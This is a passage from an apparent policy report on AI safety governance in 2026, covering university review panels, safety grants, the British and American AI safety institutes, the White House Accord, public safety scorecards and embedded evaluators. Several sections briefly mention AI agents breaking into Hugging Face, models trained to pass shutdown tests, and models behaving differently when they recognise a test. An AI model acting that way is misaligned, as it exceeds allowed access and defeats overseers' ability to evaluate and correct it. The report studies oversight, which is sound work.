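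Stanford's panel has used its influence lightly. It takes one to two weeks to give feedback, and it supported every project in its first year. It asked a team that studied sea levels how it would share its findings with nearby indigenous communities, but dropped the question after accepting the researchers' explanation that living near an ice sheet didn't make a community's sea level rise more. The process applies only to participating grant programmes, so a professor who dislikes it can look for money elsewhere.

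That last protection also limits what the review can achieve. HAI expected to award about 25 seed grants in 2026, worth up to $75,000 each, or less than $1.9 million in total. A professor with a large outside grant can ignore the programme, and those with the most computing power and the best industry connections are the most likely to have one. Extending the review to every AI project would close this gap, but it would also remove the option of avoiding the review, which keeps the threat to academic freedom fairly small. A reasonable compromise would be to require the review only for research with a clear potential for serious misuse.

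Governments have moved cautiously in that direction for work that combines AI and biology. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* describes a 2024 US policy that recommended voluntary reviews of models that could directly help someone design a dangerous pathogen or toxin. An executive order in May 2025 directed officials to revise or replace the policy. UK Research and Innovation, the main British public funder, encourages researchers to seek independent advice on misuse, and its funding terms require attention to the risk.

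### What outside money has changed

Funders can also pay for safety research directly. Several have done so since 2023, although universities were not the only organisations that could apply:

- The NSF and Open Philanthropy, a foundation, announced a $20 million programme on safe machine learning systems in 2023.
- OpenAI launched its $10 million Superalignment grants in December 2023. They included $150,000 fellowships for graduate students, half of it for computing and other research costs.
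- Open Philanthropy offered about $40 million for technical safety research in early 2025.
- The UK AI Security Institute, the British government's AI safety institute, started its Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, partly with money from OpenAI, and had supported 60 projects in eight countries.

These programmes total a little over $100 million across several years, or roughly 7% of what Google spent on DeepMind in 2021. But academic research is cheap by comparison. A $150,000 fellowship can free a student from depending on a supervisor with no interest in safety, and a professor who wins a grant can hire people for work the department would not have funded. Government institutes also employ safety researchers, so they can compete with universities for them.

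It is harder to say how much extra research the grants have produced. Some recipients would have studied safety anyway, and others may have relabelled existing projects to qualify. Grants also do not change hiring committees' standards, so a young researcher whose funding ends still needs publications that a conventional department will value.

Funders have also favoured some kinds of safety research over others. Bo and colleagues point out that the OpenAI and British programmes concentrated on technical alignment, and they argue that wording programmes this way deters researchers from proposing studies with people. A $75,000 grant would pay for dozens of computational papers at the price their interviewee gave, but only a quarter of the abandoned $300,000 experiment. One interviewee, who reviews grant proposals, had seen funders become more open to social research on AI. Another, a manager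 at a non-profit, pays for student fellowships at universities because universities have the ethics oversight that the non-profit lacks.

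## The British and American AI safety institutes

Britain and the United States each set up an AI safety institute around November 2023, when Britain hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. By 2026 the British institute had several times the money and staff of the American one, even though most frontier developers are American.

To check AI models well, a government needs people who understand them, legal power to demand access, and the political will to act on what its experts find. A country can have one of these without the others, but a legal right to examine models is of little use if nobody in the department knows how to test them, and good testers achieve little if ministers ignore their findings.

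### How Britain built a technical staff

The British government started by announcing £100 million in early 2023 for a Foundation Model Taskforce, which later became the institute, as Kraus recounts in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (2025). Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, chaired the taskforce and hired researchers from universities and AI companies, including Jade Leung, who had worked at OpenAI and is now the institute's chief technology officer.

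Ordinary civil service pay would have made this kind of hiring difficult. In 2025 the institute advertised technical posts at about £65,000 to £145,000 a year, including a special allowance that was larger than the basic salary for the most senior posts. A frontier developer can still pay several times as much, so the institute has to attract people with the work itself. Government testers can examine unreleased models from several competing companies, which they could not do as employees of any one of them.

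ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts the American institute's budget of $10 million a year at about one-eighth of the British institute's. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* also counts a government loan, which brings American funding to about $15 million for 2026, and puts British funding at almost six times that. Both comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million a year. The British institute also has more than three times as many staff, according to Transformer.

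The British institute has no power to demand access to a model, so it depends on developers' consent. Its testers seem to make good use of the access they get. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on its Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found. Neither lists any found by the American institute, although American testers may have reported some findings privately.

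This arrangement gives developers expert testing before release at little cost. They have less reason to cooperate when a test might delay a profitable launch, and British law would not stop them from offering less access next time.

The institute does have influence within government. Leung also advises the prime minister on AI, and in September 2025 a former chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, became the institute's interim director. Its staff work with the National Cyber Security Centre and contribute to regulators' work. The institute can therefore report dangerous findings to people with powers it lacks.

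### An American institute without a budget

Rob Reich, a political philosopher at Stanford, worked at the US AI Safety Institute from April 2024 to January 2025. Vice President Kamala Harris had announced the institute at the time of the Bletchley summit, but Congress never authorised or funded it. Reich (2025) says in *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance* that it ran on "couch change" left in the Commerce Department's budget. The institute was always very small, whereas the CHIPS Act, a law to support American chip manufacturing, had given the same department a fairly large team.

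Reich was roughly the institute's fifth employee. He thinks one of his main qualifications was that he cost the government nothing, because Stanford had lent him during his sabbatical. American law allows universities and foundations to pay for people who work full time for the federal government.

Loans like this bring in experts quickly, but the experts have jobs to go back to. Reich left just before the change of administration, partly because the institute's future was uncertain and partly because he wanted the rest of his sabbatical for his own projects. An outside employer may also have an interest in the policies its staff help to write. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center* describes a Senate bill from February 2026 that would address both problems by making it easier for the government to hire AI experts directly and by requiring audits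 of temporary fellows.

The institute attracted good people despite its budget, but its staff was very small. Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, joined on the same day as Reich, and Transformer reports that many consider the staff some of the strongest technical talent in Washington.

Like its British counterpart, the institute relied on companies to provide models voluntarily. In 2023 the Biden administration had negotiated access to new models before release, mainly to test for dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Reich believes the negotiation was easy because the companies benefited. They could say that they were not the only ones judging their models, and the tests might help protect them from liability after a disaster. As far as he knew, no company had withdrawn from the arrangement by the time he left.

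Reich worried that the public would treat these tests as a certificate of safety, when the staff had examined only a narrow set of dangers. He also thought the science was immature. Companies made up their own versions of red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, and published the results as evidence of responsibility. A government institute could develop tests that other researchers could repeat, but that takes time and money.

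### From Bletchley to Paris

Political interest in AI safety faded quickly after 2023. The summit that followed Bletchley, in Seoul in 2024, still emphasised safety, but France called the next one, in February 2025, the AI Action Summit. US Vice President JD Vance told the audience in Paris, "I'm not here to talk about AI safety". The summit ended with more than €100 billion in investments, and the United States and Britain refused to sign its closing statement. In June the leaders of the G7, a group of large democratic economies, issued a statement on AI that did not contain the word "safety".

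The British institute changed its name to the AI Security Institute shortly after the Paris summit. It said that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, although it had promised in 2023 to study bias and misinformation. A few months later the American institute, which had been created to find dangers in AI models, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its duties now also included protecting American technology from burdensome regulation by foreign governments.

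A new name is weak evidence of a change in priorities. A few weeks after the British announcement, Reich said the renaming was mostly branding. Both institutes continued to test for cyberattacks and weapons, and the British one also began to fund alignment research. But the narrower remit mattered to people worried about discrimination, because neither government had replaced the work it was dropping.

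### The case for holding back

Kraus attributes much of the change to the Trump administration, which threatened tariffs over foreign digital rules and treated "AI safety" as a possible cover for left-wing policy. But some governments had changed their minds before Trump's election. France had proposed extending the EU's AI Act to general-purpose models, but in late 2023 it joined Germany and Italy in arguing for voluntary self-regulation instead.

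The main reason was the cost to new companies. Cédric O, a co-founder of the French developer Mistral and a former minister for digital affairs, warned that compliance costs could kill the company. Mistral had raised €105 million in June 2023. A hypothetical compliance cost of €5 million a year would have used up nearly 5% of that money annually, but only a tiny fraction of Google's revenue. O had a financial interest in the outcome, but fixed costs are harder for small companies to bear.

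Early rules can also require the wrong things. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan argued that AI was too important "to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". Reich's description of testing partly supports this argument, although he wants stronger standards. If experts can't yet agree on what makes a good test, a law that requires particular tests may lock in bad ones, and companies will spend money on them instead of looking for real dangers.

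Supporters of light regulation also worry that if American companies slow down and Chinese ones don't, the most powerful models may come from China, where American regulators have no control. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model, which made this seem more likely and caused record losses in the shares of the American chip company Nvidia.

These are good arguments against rules that delay every release, but less convincing reasons to keep a government institute small. Voluntary tests place little burden on industry, and officials who understand a model can aim any restrictions at the actual danger. A technological lead also makes the world safer only if the leader uses some of that lead to take precautions. Critics can fairly reply that a testing office may grow into a regulator. A draft bill in the US House of Representatives, for example, would have CAISI license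 the organisations that audit AI models.

### Safety policy when governments lose interest

Political interest may return, and there is useful work to do in the meantime. Jess Whittlestone, who advises on AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, suggests working along three lines at once in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*. The first is to make better arguments for safety to officials and the public, which helps only if they would care more once they knew more.

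Whittlestone also recommends policies that reduce AI risks while serving goals that a government already has. A government that wants economic growth might fund AI tools for developing vaccines, which would also help against an engineered disease. One that worries about national security has its own reasons to monitor AI capabilities and prepare for a major cyberattack. She insists that the policy must really serve the other goal, because disguising a safety policy as something else would mislead officials.

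The institutes' own history supports this approach. Reich thought that concentrating on national security had helped the American institute survive the change of government, since the new administration had as much reason as the old one to fear biological weapons. CAISI also found a way to be useful to other departments when it agreed in March 2026 to help federal agencies evaluate the AI tools they use (Smith, 2026, *GSA, CAISI Partner to Advance Federal AI Evaluation*). But a small staff that spends more time on other agencies' software has less time to test frontier models.

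Whittlestone also suggests preparing detailed proposals for when an accident or a surprising new capability makes politicians pay attention. This happened in 2026, when the American institute was in poor condition to use the opportunity.

### How American officials sidelined their experts

CAISI lost leaders and much of its public role within a few months:

- In April the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic.
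- In May the Commerce Department took down a web page about CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, without explanation.
- In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. By August, members of Congress were asking why.
- Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. The head of CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, then became acting director as well.

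During the same period the government intervened in the AI market more forcefully than before. The Commerce Department used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the administration delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before it went offline, but Transformer reports that CAISI's findings had little influence. The decision came out of a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

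So the United States had the legal power to keep a product from customers and officials willing to use it, but those officials were not the people who understood the models. This should also alarm anyone who worries about the cost of regulation, because a company can't prepare for a decision that depends on who has influence with the president. Transformer's main funder, the foundation Coefficient Giving, also pays for AI safety research, so the outlet may favour a stronger institute. But the Associated Press independently reported the dismissal, the lack of a permanent leader and the end of publication.

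On 25 June the House Science Committee approved a bill to put CAISI into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Legal status would make it harder for a president to abolish the centre and might help it to recruit. The bill would raise its funding to $20 million, the most that a House rule allowed. Lawmakers had discussed closer to $100 million, which would have given CAISI slightly more funding than its British counterpart. OpenAI also asked policymakers for more money and support for the centre.

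The two countries' positions differ more in staff and political support than in law:

| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| People who understand the models | Since 2023, with more than three times the American number by 2026 | Since 2024, but very few, and no permanent director by late 2026 |
| Legal power to demand access | None | None for the institute, although the Commerce Department restricted models through export controls in 2026 |
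| Political will | Strong in 2023, weaker on new laws by 2025, but still enough to fund the institute | Strong in the White House until January 2025 but not in Congress, then weak, with sudden interventions in 2026 |

Britain's advantage owes a lot to timing. The government committed £100 million and hired people while interest was high, and it is easier to keep a team that has a budget and a record of useful work than to start one. The Biden administration was just as interested but didn't get money from Congress, so its institute was more vulnerable when the president changed.

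The European Union has the legal powers that both institutes lack. Under the AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office can demand documents from the makers of general-purpose models and test the models itself. Since August 2026, the Commission has also been able to fine these companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. To use these powers, the office needs staff who can design tests and argue about the results with a company's engineers. When the Commission set up the office in 2024, it planned for about 140 staff, but these included lawyers, economists and administrators, and the office also has to promote AI in Europe. Reich argues that a law passed without expert standards behind it is practically impossible to enforce. Political support for the Act is also uncertain. Kraus notes that in 2025 Sweden's prime minister called for a pause in its rollout, and that the Trump administration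 lobbied against it.

### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The breach at Hugging Face and similar incidents brought AI safety back to the White House. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended the meeting but did not sign.

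The companies agreed to monitor their models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks and chemical weapons, and to prevent the models from hacking other systems. Each company will have an internal team to check that these controls work, an independent auditor or evaluator to assess them, and an independent board committee to receive the reports. The Accord does not name a common auditor or a testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so companies can choose how demanding their audits are.

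Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and self-policing, but his administration has not said how it will check that companies comply. Meyer and Rowan would expect decoupling in this situation. A company can appoint a committee and hire an auditor, and outsiders may never learn whether either changed a decision.

The Accord also gives government experts less to do than earlier arrangements did. Under Biden's voluntary commitments of 2023, federal staff tested the models. In June 2026 Trump had ordered a voluntary system for government scrutiny of models before release. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes the Accord as a move away from such scrutiny, and none of the Accord's four layers of control includes a government tester.

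Still, the Accord could have some legal effect. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that voluntary commitments can gradually shape what people consider reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. A court that applies the Hand test to an AI accident might ask why a developer skipped a precaution that six of its competitors had promised to take. The signatories also accept that their commitments might become law "over time", and Congress is considering a bill, the FRONTIER Act, with many of the same requirements. But the companies also plan to meet regularly to set standards, which may expose them to antitrust claims. Plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development.

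On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. He had just ordered agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the force. He is a lawyer who used to run the financial markets regulator and has no background in the technology industry, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). The other leaders come from the Pentagon, the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office. None of the four comes from the Commerce Department, where CAISI's testers work.

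The Force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, so its report is due around the start of February 2027. Its charter also covers how the government learns about breaches and hacks, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. The Force is to recommend improvements within existing legal authority, so it may improve coordination without giving anyone a new right to inspect a model.

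Its first aim is to keep the United States ahead. Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high" and argued that being first would put the country in a better position to deal with the dangers. For that to work, somebody in government has to understand the most advanced models well enough to recognise those dangers.

The clearest later steps have mostly been name changes. On 13 November the Pentagon's AI office became the Super Intelligence Office, but its programmes continued as before, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026). CAISI is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

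A change in whom CAISSI reports to could matter more. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked its leaders to report informally to one of the president's offices. Critics fear that political staff could soften findings that embarrass the technology industry, and the public would have trouble noticing because CAISSI no longer publishes its reports. Others think being closer to the president could bring it more attention and money. In early November the centre still had $10 million a year and no permanent director.

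## Public scorecards that grade companies

Since the Trump administration stopped the American institute from publishing its assessments, the public has relied more on outsiders with no special access. Some of them grade companies and publish the results. They use company disclosures, news reports and test scores to judge every company against the same list of questions. Companies don't have to agree to this, so graders can cover firms that would never give an evaluator access.

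A bad grade changes a company's decision only if it costs the company something. In the earlier example, a firm skipped $50 million of safety work because it expected to gain only $20 million from it. A bad grade would have to cost the firm more than $30 million to make the work worthwhile. If the firm makes 40 cents of profit on each extra dollar of sales, it would have to lose more than $75 million in sales. That is less than 1% of sales for a firm that sells $10 billion a year, but customers have to know about the grade and care about it. Investors, legislators and people choosing between job offers could also make a bad grade expensive.

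### How the AI Safety Index works

The best-known scorecard for frontier developers comes from a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), its fourth edition, came out in July and covers nine companies. It has 37 indicators in six domains:

- Risk assessment (6 indicators) covers tests for dangerous capabilities, access for outside testers and rewards for people who find flaws.
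- Current harms (9) covers scores on safety benchmarks, privacy, serious incidents and military use.
- Safety frameworks (4) covers how a company identifies, measures and reduces risks, and who is responsible for them.
- Existential safety (4) covers plans and research for controlling AI systems that match or exceed human abilities.
- Governance and accountability (4) covers a company's legal structure and its treatment of whistleblowers.
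- Information sharing (10) covers technical disclosures, voluntary commitments and the company's position on regulation.

The Future of Life Institute's staff collected evidence until 3 June 2026, mostly from the companies' own documents. They also sent each company a 35-question survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai completed. The answers can add useful details. In the published answers from 2025, xAI said it had not commissioned any independent testing for dangerous capabilities before releasing its model. OpenAI named five outside testers but said they needed its approval to publish their findings before release.

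Seven experts on AI and its governance then graded the companies from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0). Each reviewer graded only the domains they knew well and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades for each domain, then averaged the six domains to get an overall score. It keeps the individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the reviewers disagreed.

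The institute cannot check most of what companies tell it and has to assume that official reports are true, so its grades can miss a lot. Its reviewers ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment because the company tested for a wide range of dangers and used several outside testers. That same month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and the warning signs from May became public only afterwards. The reviewers did notice OpenAI's disclosure that outside testing had finished only after a period of broad internal use, and they advised the company to assess the risks of internal use first.

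### Who rose and who fell

The previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), came out in December. The overall scores changed as follows:

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Change | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | −0.01 | 1st, unchanged |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | −0.03 | 2nd, unchanged |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | −0.07 | 3rd, unchanged |
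| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 | 6th to 4th |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | −0.24 | 5th, unchanged |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | −0.11 | 8th to 6th |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | −0.52 | 4th to 7th |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | −0.55 | 7th to 8th |
| Mistral | Not graded | 0.33 | – | New, 9th |

Meta's rise in the ranking overstates its progress. In December, only 0.07 points separated the companies in fourth, fifth and sixth place. Meta would have come fourth in July even if its score had stayed at 1.10, because xAI's and Z.ai's scores both fell. Meta did improve its safety framework, carry out more tests and answer the survey for the first time. But its grade for current harms dropped from D+ to D-, and one reviewer cited its record on children's safety.

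xAI's fall reflects a real drop in its score. Reviewers criticised reports that its Grok chatbot had produced sexualised images of people, including minors. They also found gaps in its testing and no evidence of a meaningful safety team. xAI stopped answering the survey as well. DeepSeek lost slightly more points than xAI but only one place.

Letter grades can make small changes look important. OpenAI went from C+ to C on a difference of 0.03 points, and the text of the new edition still lists its grade as C+ in one place. Two of the eight reviewers had also left since December, one had joined, and the institute had added indicators for serious incidents and military use. Changes of a few hundredths of a point therefore mean very little, but the half-point drops at xAI and DeepSeek are harder to attribute to the new panel and indicators.

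The Future of Life Institute still listed the summer edition on its website in early December 2026. No published grade yet reflects the Hugging Face breach or the pauses that followed.

Mistral, which came last, rejected the method. It told Axios that the Index penalises companies that release their models' weights, because their customers can then add whatever safety controls they need. It also argued that a few companies deciding in private what is safe for everyone is itself a risk, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports that Max Tegmark, the MIT professor who chairs the institute, told AFP it had contacted Mistral "many, many times" about the survey without a response.

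### Has a grade changed what a company does?

The clearest effect so far is that more companies answer the survey. The reviewers asked Meta in December to complete it, and Meta had done so by June. Anthropic and Google DeepMind had started answering in the previous round. But completing the survey takes a large company almost no effort, and it counts as one of the 37 indicators. Tegmark told Axios that the survey was already affecting "internal discussions" at companies, but he has an interest in saying so and gave no example.

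More expensive requests had less success:

| Company | What reviewers asked for in December 2025 | What they found in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Measurable thresholds for danger | They repeated the request, and Anthropic had also withdrawn its pledge to pause alone |
| OpenAI | Measurable thresholds and less lobbying against state safety laws | They repeated the first request and still saw a gap between its lobbying and its promises |
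| Meta | Stronger protection for whistleblowers | It was still enforcing a non-disparagement agreement |
| xAI | Broader and more independent risk assessment | It had no test data on AI research abilities |
| Z.ai | A public safety framework and whistleblower policy | It had published neither |

To show that a grade caused a change, researchers would need a company that did something the graders had requested, after it was graded and without a new law or scandal that could explain it. They would also need to find that similar ungraded companies had not made the same change. Internal emails or staff testimony could help by showing whether managers discussed the grade before deciding.

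Whistleblower policies are the most promising evidence that scorecards change what companies do, but that evidence is mixed. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) found that only OpenAI had published its full policy, and only after press reports about its exit agreements. Campaigners used this finding in *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*. In the next round of the index, Anthropic promised to release its policy, and it had done so by mid-2026. But California's frontier AI law, which has its own whistleblowing rules, took effect in between and may also have prompted the release. Google DeepMind and Meta, which faced the same criticism, still had not published their full policies.

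The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports people who report dangers at AI companies, reviewed OpenAI's three-page policy for raising concerns and sent its findings to the company's leaders. OpenAI then published a 13-page version in January 2026. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) counts 8 of its 13 recommendations as significantly or partially addressed. In the new policy, OpenAI treats AI safety concerns as a separate category and promises to acknowledge reports within two business days.

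OpenAI told AIWI that it was already revising the policy when the recommendations arrived. The new text links to the California law, which gave OpenAI another reason to act. However, the policy doesn't explicitly promise some things the law requires, such as monthly updates to whistleblowers. It also includes a check for retaliation after a case closes, which addresses one of AIWI's criticisms. A company trying only to comply with the law would probably have started with the legal requirements, so AIWI may have influenced some of the details even if OpenAI had already decided to rewrite the policy.

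### Scoring promises to the White House

A scorecard can also test whether companies keep specific promises. Wang, Huang and colleagues, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, graded the 16 companies that signed the Biden administration's voluntary commitments in 2023 and 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the original wording. A company got a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described.

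Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 (75.6%), and the whole team discussed the rest. This makes the scores easier to check than the Index's grades, especially because the team published its evidence and reasons for each score.

OpenAI scored highest with 25 points out of 30 (83.3%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple, which signed a year later than most of the others, came last with 13.3%. The average score was just over 50%. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69%, and the eight that joined two months later averaged 44.6%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' practices were already closer to the commitments, so their high scores don't show that signing changed anything.

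Companies scored lowest on the commitment to protect model weights from theft. Eleven scored zero and none got full marks. The paper gives the average as both 17% and 22.9%, but the lower figure fits the companies' individual scores. A zero means that a company published no evidence, so it may have good security that it prefers not to describe. Some secrecy is sensible because details could help an attacker, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft each showed that they met two of the three indicators.

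The companies also scored low on empowering their trust and safety teams, which deal with misuse and harm to users. They had promised to do this, but only Google and Inflection had published evidence that these teams had the money or authority to act. OpenAI had published none, although it had the highest overall score.

High scores could be misleading too. Companies averaged 92.2% on marking AI-generated images and sound, but half of them received the points automatically because they didn't make models that produce either. Wang and colleagues recommend that future agreements define compliance, assign each company the duties that fit it and require a public progress report, perhaps after six months. The White House Accord of September 2026 does little of this, so anyone grading its signatories will have much the same trouble.

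### Investors who press companies privately

Public criticism can make a company defensive, but shareholders can raise the same problems in private. The World Benchmarking Alliance, a non-profit that ranks large companies on their social impact, set up a coalition in 2022 to raise AI ethics with companies this way. By late 2025 it included 14 civil-society groups and 64 investors, who managed $11.3 trillion. Small groups of investors contact selected technology companies, ask about their rules for AI and suggest improvements. The alliance supports these talks with its scorecard, which provides public data on 200 companies.

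The coalition first asked 44 companies to publish ethical principles for AI. According to the World Benchmarking Alliance's *Plugging the AI transparency gap* (2025), 19 of them (43%) did so for the first time within about a year and a half. The coalition later contacted more companies and began asking how they put their principles into practice. Of 76 companies, 52 had responded by November 2025, and 31 agreed to meet investors online.

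Some companies said privately that the investors had prompted or accelerated their decision to publish. This is better evidence than any available for the AI Safety Index, although companies have a reason to flatter their shareholders. Of 100 companies that the alliance had followed since 2020, 15 had principles in 2021 and 30 had them by early 2023. But the investors only began their outreach in September 2022, and ChatGPT came out two months later, so many of these companies would probably have acted anyway.

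The alliance reports that the companies it chose for talks tended to be the ones that published new principles, but it doesn't compare them with similar companies that nobody approached. It could get much better evidence by choosing at random which companies to approach first. If those companies then published new principles more often than the ones still waiting, the talks would be the most likely reason.

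Publishing principles is also a weak test, as the alliance itself recognises. Few companies explained how they applied their principles, and the share of these documents that mentioned human rights fell from 60% to 53%. The coalition is concerned more with responsible AI in general than with catastrophic risk.

Of the five biggest technology companies, only Microsoft engaged actively with the investors, while Amazon, Apple, Alphabet and Meta mostly ignored them. Seventeen companies responded to private pressure from investors but not to the alliance's researchers, who assessed them publicly, and 19 responded only to the researchers. An investor relations department may prefer a confidential conversation to a public score, but it can also keep investors away from the staff who know about AI.

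### What happened to firms with poor environmental ratings

Better causal evidence comes from research on pollution. In *How Firms Respond to Being Rated* (2010), Aaron Chatterji and Michael Toffel studied several hundred American companies and their ratings from KLD, a research firm that advised socially minded investors. KLD began rating many more companies in the early 2000s, so they could compare companies that had just received a poor rating with others that had a better rating or none. They measured how companies responded using the toxic emissions that companies have to report to the US government.

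The companies with poor ratings later improved their environmental performance more than the others. Most of the difference came from companies in heavily regulated industries and from those that still had cheap ways to improve.

This result is more convincing because it is based on emissions data, which a company couldn't improve just by writing a better environmental policy. The main doubt is that KLD did not assign poor ratings at random. A dirty factory has more room to improve than a clean one, and some of these companies might have cut their emissions without the rating.

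The result probably applies only partly to AI. AI companies face fewer rules than chemical plants did, so a bad grade is less likely to lead to an inspection. They can still make easy improvements, such as publishing a whistleblower policy, and a grade is most likely to prompt changes of this kind. Researchers also have no equivalent of the emissions data for AI safety, so they can't easily tell whether a company with a rising grade has become safer or has only improved its documents.

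### Objections to grading

Critics can reasonably say that scorecards reward paperwork. Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B- in the next edition after the company rewrote its policy with a weaker promise. One reviewer thought this retreat had damaged safety frameworks throughout the industry, but the panel still judged Anthropic's document the most detailed. A company could conclude that extra detail makes up for a weaker promise.

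The Index has some protection against this because its reviewers look at benchmark results, incidents and how companies have treated people who spoke up. Meta's whistleblowing policy got reasonable marks for quality, for example, but the reviewers marked the company down because its conduct didn't match the policy. Published rules are useful even when companies write them for the grade, since employees and journalists can point to them when a company breaks them.

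Graders' own priorities also affect the results. The Future of Life Institute has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic risk, and Axios notes that several of its reviewers share that concern. In 2025 the institute organised a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. One of its indicators is whether a company has endorsed that call, so a company that sincerely disagrees loses credit.

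However, this seems to affect the overall level of the grades more than the ranking. Recalculating the scores from the published letter grades without the existential safety domain leaves the order unchanged, except for Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which were almost tied. Wang and colleagues used a different rubric with no such domain and also placed OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in their top three. But both scorecards rely heavily on what companies disclose, so they could share the same mistake.

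Mistral's complaint about open models is partly fair. One indicator is whether a company stops customers from removing a model's safeguards, which is very difficult once anyone can download the weights. But Mistral had not published a safety framework, which it could do without closing its models. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud also release open models, and both scored higher than xAI, whose main models are closed.

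An overall grade can also hide a serious problem in one area. Anthropic came first even though the reviewers criticised its military work, including a reported link to a strike on a school in Iran that killed around 120 children. In *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026), Sabina Nong, who led the Index's evidence collection, says that Anthropic's rules restrict particular uses of its models rather than their outcomes. Even a fatal mistake by the model might therefore not break them. For readers who care about military use, the evidence for that indicator is more useful than the overall C+.

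Scorecards have the least influence on companies that don't care about their grades. xAI received a D in December, then stopped answering the survey and got an F. Investors also have little power over some of the largest companies. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, so other shareholders can't outvote him.

A grade can still affect such a company through people with more power over it. Kogen (2024), whose work Wang and colleagues discuss, studied a similar index of how technology companies treat users' rights. She interviewed representatives of 11 companies and 14 civil-society groups, and found that the index gave campaigners clear, newsworthy information they could use. Legislators could likewise use grades to decide which practices to make compulsory. The people behind the AI Safety Index don't expect grades to be enough by themselves. Nong told Krishan that corporate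 self-governance is inadequate, and Tegmark wants binding safety standards for every company.

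## Independent evaluators working inside AI companies

Graders can judge only what a company makes public. An outsider with access can check the company's claims against its own records, test unreleased models and ask the staff what happened. Suppose a developer reports that its model doesn't resist being switched off. John Steidley of Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, says outsiders need internal records to find out whether the developer trained the model to do well on that particular test, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*.

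Until recently, developers mostly invited outsiders to test a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains what such tests miss. A model can do serious damage before then, while the company is using it internally. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every model in use and how staff respond to a warning. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, argues that testing the finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face breach, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to be an embedded evaluator, but its point about timing is hard to dispute.

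### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 under the older kind of arrangement. METR signed a confidentiality agreement and needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team before publishing its text.

OpenAI gave METR the finished model, a second version without the usual restrictions, and the model's unedited chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The company also answered questions about its safety claims and described internal incidents.

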